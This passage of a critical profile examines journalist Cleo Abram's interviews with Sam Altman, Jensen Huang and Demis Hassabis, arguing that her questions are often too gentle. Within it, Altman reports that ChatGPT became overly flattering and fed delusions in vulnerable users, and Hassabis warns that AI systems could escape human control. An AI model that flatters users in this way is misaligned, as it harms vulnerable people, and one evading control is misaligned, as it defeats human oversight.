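Abram turned to the objections late in the video. She said one person with these tools might do the work of 20 designers, but that earlier technologies had also ended jobs, such as typesetting, and created new ones, such as hers. She asked what an AI company may fairly learn from other people's art at such a scale, and warned that convincing photographic fakes were only months away. But she also saw wider access as a benefit, because creative people live everywhere and not all of them can get art degrees or expensive software. She thought the public could still influence how people used the tools, without having to accept or reject them entirely.

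The video's title suggests a fight, but its coverage of the dispute is thin. The chapter on whether artists should worry lasts 47 seconds, and the artist who appears most is Justin, who worked on the show and enjoyed using DALL-E 2.

### From scripts to long interviews

Abram later added *Huge Conversations*, a series of long interviews with people who build or discover important technologies. She has described it as an explainer that she and her guest make together, live. Abram writes a source beside every sentence in her scripted episodes, but in an interview the guest makes most of the claims, often about their own company, and nobody checks them on screen unless she does it on the spot.

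Her guests have included Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, and Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia. The Huang interview came out on 27 January 2025 and lasts about an hour. Abram planned it in three parts: how we got here, what is happening now and what comes next. The order helps viewers who missed the start of the story, much as Vox's explainers did. It also moves from history to Huang's own forecasts, which no one can check yet.

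By June 2025, Semafor was calling her one of the most important technology journalists in the world and, in its headline, a "professional optimist".

### Sam Altman and GPT-5

Two months later Abram interviewed Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, about the company's new model, GPT-5. In the transcript, The Singju Post's *Sam Altman Shows Me GPT 5… And What’s Next* (2025), Altman at one point refers to the launch as still to come, so they probably recorded the interview just before the release. Abram had used the model for only a couple of hours and had to take much of what he said about it on trust.

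Abram told Altman at the start that she wouldn't ask about valuation, fundraising or the fight to hire AI researchers, because other journalists covered those subjects well. Yet her introduction, in Versolexis's automatic transcript, describes a global race with the highest stakes anyone has seen and hundreds of billions of dollars behind it. Her choice excluded several of the questions that would explain how that race works.

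Abram planned to "time travel" with Altman into the future he wants to build. She also read out questions from other technology leaders. Patrick Collison, who runs the payments company Stripe, asked in which year a general-purpose language model would make a significant scientific discovery outside mathematics. In one of the few answers that included a date, Altman bet that by late 2027 most people would agree this had happened. Huang asked how one AI could know what is true for people of every culture if truth depends on values and background. Altman said everyone would use the same basic model, with added context to suit a person or community.

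Both questions were good ones, but they came from Altman's peers. Abram read out none from an artist, an office worker or a regulator.

Abram asked Altman to imagine that they were both graduating from college in 2035. Some AI leaders had predicted that AI would replace half of entry-level office workers within five years, and she asked what he hoped the world would look like. He suggested that a graduate might leave on a well-paid mission to explore the solar system, then said ten years was too far ahead to imagine. Abram moved the date to 2030 and said the prediction implied a very different world from the one she had graduated into.

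This drew a more useful answer. Altman agreed that some kinds of jobs would disappear, and said he worried less about a 22-year-old than about a 62-year-old who did not want to retrain. He thought a graduate would be the luckiest in history. When Abram asked why, he said one person could now probably start a company that would be worth more than a billion dollars. She did not go on to ask whether he accepted the prediction about entry-level jobs or what would happen to the many graduates who don't found companies.

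Abram asked Altman how teenagers in 2030 would know what was real, using the example of a viral clip of rabbits bouncing on a trampoline, which many viewers had enjoyed before learning that AI made it. Altman mentioned cryptographic signatures, which could show who vouched for a recording, but he expected people simply to become less strict about what counts as real. He said that phone cameras already alter photos and that holiday pictures leave out the queue of tourists. Abram suggested that this made it a matter of education, and they moved on. Her harmless example made Altman's answer easier to accept. Five years earlier, she had reported on a woman whose photos someone had turned into pornography, and the public getting used to unreal images would not help that woman.

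Abram worried that people might use AI as an "escape hatch for thinking". Weightlifters gain more from a slow squat than a quick one because their muscles spend longer under strain, and she said her best work had also needed a long struggle. She anticipated the usual reply that calculators had let people move on to harder mathematics. Altman said some people used ChatGPT to avoid thinking and others to think more than ever. He said the most engaged 5% of users inspired him, and Abram didn't ask about the rest.

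Abram's most searching question to Altman about helping people was what he had decided that was best for the world but not for winning the race. He replied that OpenAI did not chase growth at its users' expense. When she asked for a specific example, he said that it hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT yet. Abram remarked that this would probably keep people on the service longer, then changed the subject. Leaving out one product for now is a small sacrifice, and she could have asked for a second example.

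Abram pressed harder on who would suffer. AI leaders had told her that the change would be ten times bigger and ten times faster than the Industrial Revolution, which she noted had been very hard on many people for about a century. "Who still gets hurt in the meantime?" she asked. Altman said he didn't know what it would be like to live through. She pointed out that earlier revolutions had led to sanitation and labour protections only after conditions became terrible, and asked what governments could do in advance this time. He said the social contract might have to change and that the best step would be to make computing power for AI abundant and cheap. Abram did not point out that this matched his business plan, since OpenAI was already trying to build as much computing power as it could.

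Altman later described a future assistant that would sit in on such interviews and give her notes afterwards. It might tell her that he hadn't given a good answer and that she should "really drill him on that".

### Safety, regulation and extinction

Abram had promised viewers a discussion first of how OpenAI was building its technology and then of how it would make sure the technology helped people. She and Altman discussed the first topic clearly and at length, covering chips, energy, data and better algorithms, but addressed the second only in scattered remarks. Altman never explained how OpenAI tests a model before release or what would make it hold one back, and Abram did not ask.

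Abram said the public shared responsibility for AI because people use it and elect those who will regulate it. She told Altman that she wasn't asking about specific federal rules, though he could discuss them if he liked. He talked instead about the transistor, which spread into everything until most people forgot the companies that made it. The comparison plays down the role of AI companies, and the two did not go on to discuss regulation.

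When Abram asked about mistakes, Altman said the worst thing OpenAI had done with ChatGPT was to let it become too flattering, which annoyed most users but encouraged delusions in some who were mentally fragile. The company had been paying more attention to dangers such as biological weapons. Abram asked how OpenAI makes a model less of a "yes man", and he said it shows the model examples of better replies. He added that some users had begged for the old version because no one else in their lives had encouraged them. He also said a single researcher could change how ChatGPT speaks to everyone, which he called a crazy amount of power. When she asked what he had thought next, he talked about procedures for testing and announcing such changes.

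Near the end, Abram asked a question she hadn't planned. She said some people building AI expected a very useful future, while others said it would kill everyone but kept building it anyway, and she wanted to know what she was missing. Altman said he couldn't understand the second group either, although he could sympathise with someone who saw a 1% chance of disaster and worked to reduce it.

Abram began to list the ways people think AI could go wrong, such as a system pursuing a task too far or society relying on it too heavily, but said they didn't need to get into this "on an optimistic show". She had asked about the psychology of people who fear extinction, but not whether they might be right. Altman had signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Abram didn't bring it up or ask how likely he thought extinction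 was.

### Demis Hassabis in 2026

Abram handled the subject differently with Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They spoke around March 2026, judging by his remark that DeepMind's famous Go match had been almost exactly ten years earlier. In *The Hardest Problem AI Ever Solved, with Google DeepMind CEO*, Abram again ruled out discussing finances, along with his management style. She brought a Jenga tower to use as a visual aid, with the name of a DeepMind project on each block, and they played as they talked.

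She argued that the AI systems that most affect people's lives are ones they never see, such as tools for designing drugs. AlphaFold suited this argument and her skills as an explainer. Finding the shape of one protein had once taken years and hundreds of thousands of dollars, but DeepMind realised that it could use AlphaFold to predict the shapes of about 200 million proteins in a year and give the results away.

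Abram also told Hassabis that she had struggled to find a drug she could take today that AlphaFold had helped create. He said more than three million scientists used the system and that some drugs were now in trials. His favourite result so far was the structure of a large protein complex that controls what enters the nucleus of a cell. When Abram suggested this might lead to treatments, he said it was more a matter of basic biology.

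She then told viewers something she had not told Altman, that being really optimistic includes "fully thinking through the ways in which something can go wrong" and how to prevent it. She picked out the block for a DeepMind system that beats people at a war game, recalled footage of its engineers cheering, and asked what it would mean if the war were real.

Abram followed this strong opening with a gentler question. She didn't want to discuss particular companies or contracts, because she hoped the interview would still be useful in ten years. She asked what Hassabis would want governments to use AI for if he had a magic wand. He chose public health, education and energy, and she never asked which military uses he would refuse.

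Hassabis brought up the dangers himself. He worried about people or states using AI to do harm, and about AI systems escaping human control as they became able to carry out whole tasks alone, perhaps within two to four years. When Abram asked which fears people overrate and which they neglect, he said these two were neglected and that deepfakes were a small issue by comparison. He described SynthID, Google's hidden watermark for AI-made images, and called for international cooperation on safety research. A watermark can show that an image is fake, but people like Bell and Martin need someone to stop others from making or sharing it. Abram then asked what humans can do that AI can't.

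### Whether access makes the questions too easy

Interviews like these depend on powerful people agreeing to them, which gives the interviewer a reason to be gentle. A chief executive who knows that nobody will ask about money has less to fear from an hour on camera. In June 2025, Ben Smith and Max Tani, the hosts of Semafor's podcast, talked with Abram about how she handles conversations with people such as Zuckerberg and Huang.

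In the interviews, Abram defends her approach by saying that other journalists already cover the business side. She also told viewers of the Hassabis interview that she wanted to show them the future he hopes to build so they could judge it for themselves.

The first defence is weaker because, as Hassabis told her, money and safety are not separate subjects. In one of her best questions, Abram asked him what the world had gained and lost when ChatGPT brought AI out of the laboratory. His answer was largely about competition. He would have preferred to develop AI more slowly, with scientists collaborating carefully for perhaps another decade or two, but said commercial pressure and the rivalry between the United States and China had locked everyone into a race.

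Viewers are left to decide for themselves but mostly hear one side. Near the end of the interview, Hassabis described a future of nearly free energy, much longer lives and travel to the stars, which he thought could happen within 50 years. "I believe you," Abram said. She called his science-fiction future her favourite part in a post that appears on me.sh's *Cleo Constantine Abram*.

Her friendliness gets guests to talk. Altman described a serious failure at some length, and Hassabis was frank about a race his own company is in. But in both interviews she followed up more often on vague answers than on answers that were convenient for the guest.

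### What Abram herself thinks about AI

Abram's guests make most of the predictions on her show, and her own views are more modest. She told Altman that health was where AI could do the most good. She believes that every major advance in technology creates a mess that society has to clean up, and that winning the race to build AI is very different from building the future that is best for most people. She has not given a date for superintelligence or a probability of disaster in these interviews.

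She is also open about finding AI unsettling. When Hassabis said that AI might eventually match most human abilities, she admitted that she was looking, as humans always have, for a reason why people are special. Each time she thought of one, such as making art, she remembered that AI could do it too.

Few of Abram's views on AI tools for video makers are on record. YouTube credits her with the point that powerful tools bring responsibility, in an article about her conversation with one of its executives. In the same article, YouTube promotes its own AI products, which it says can suggest ideas, draft scripts and dub videos into other languages, but it doesn't say that she uses them.
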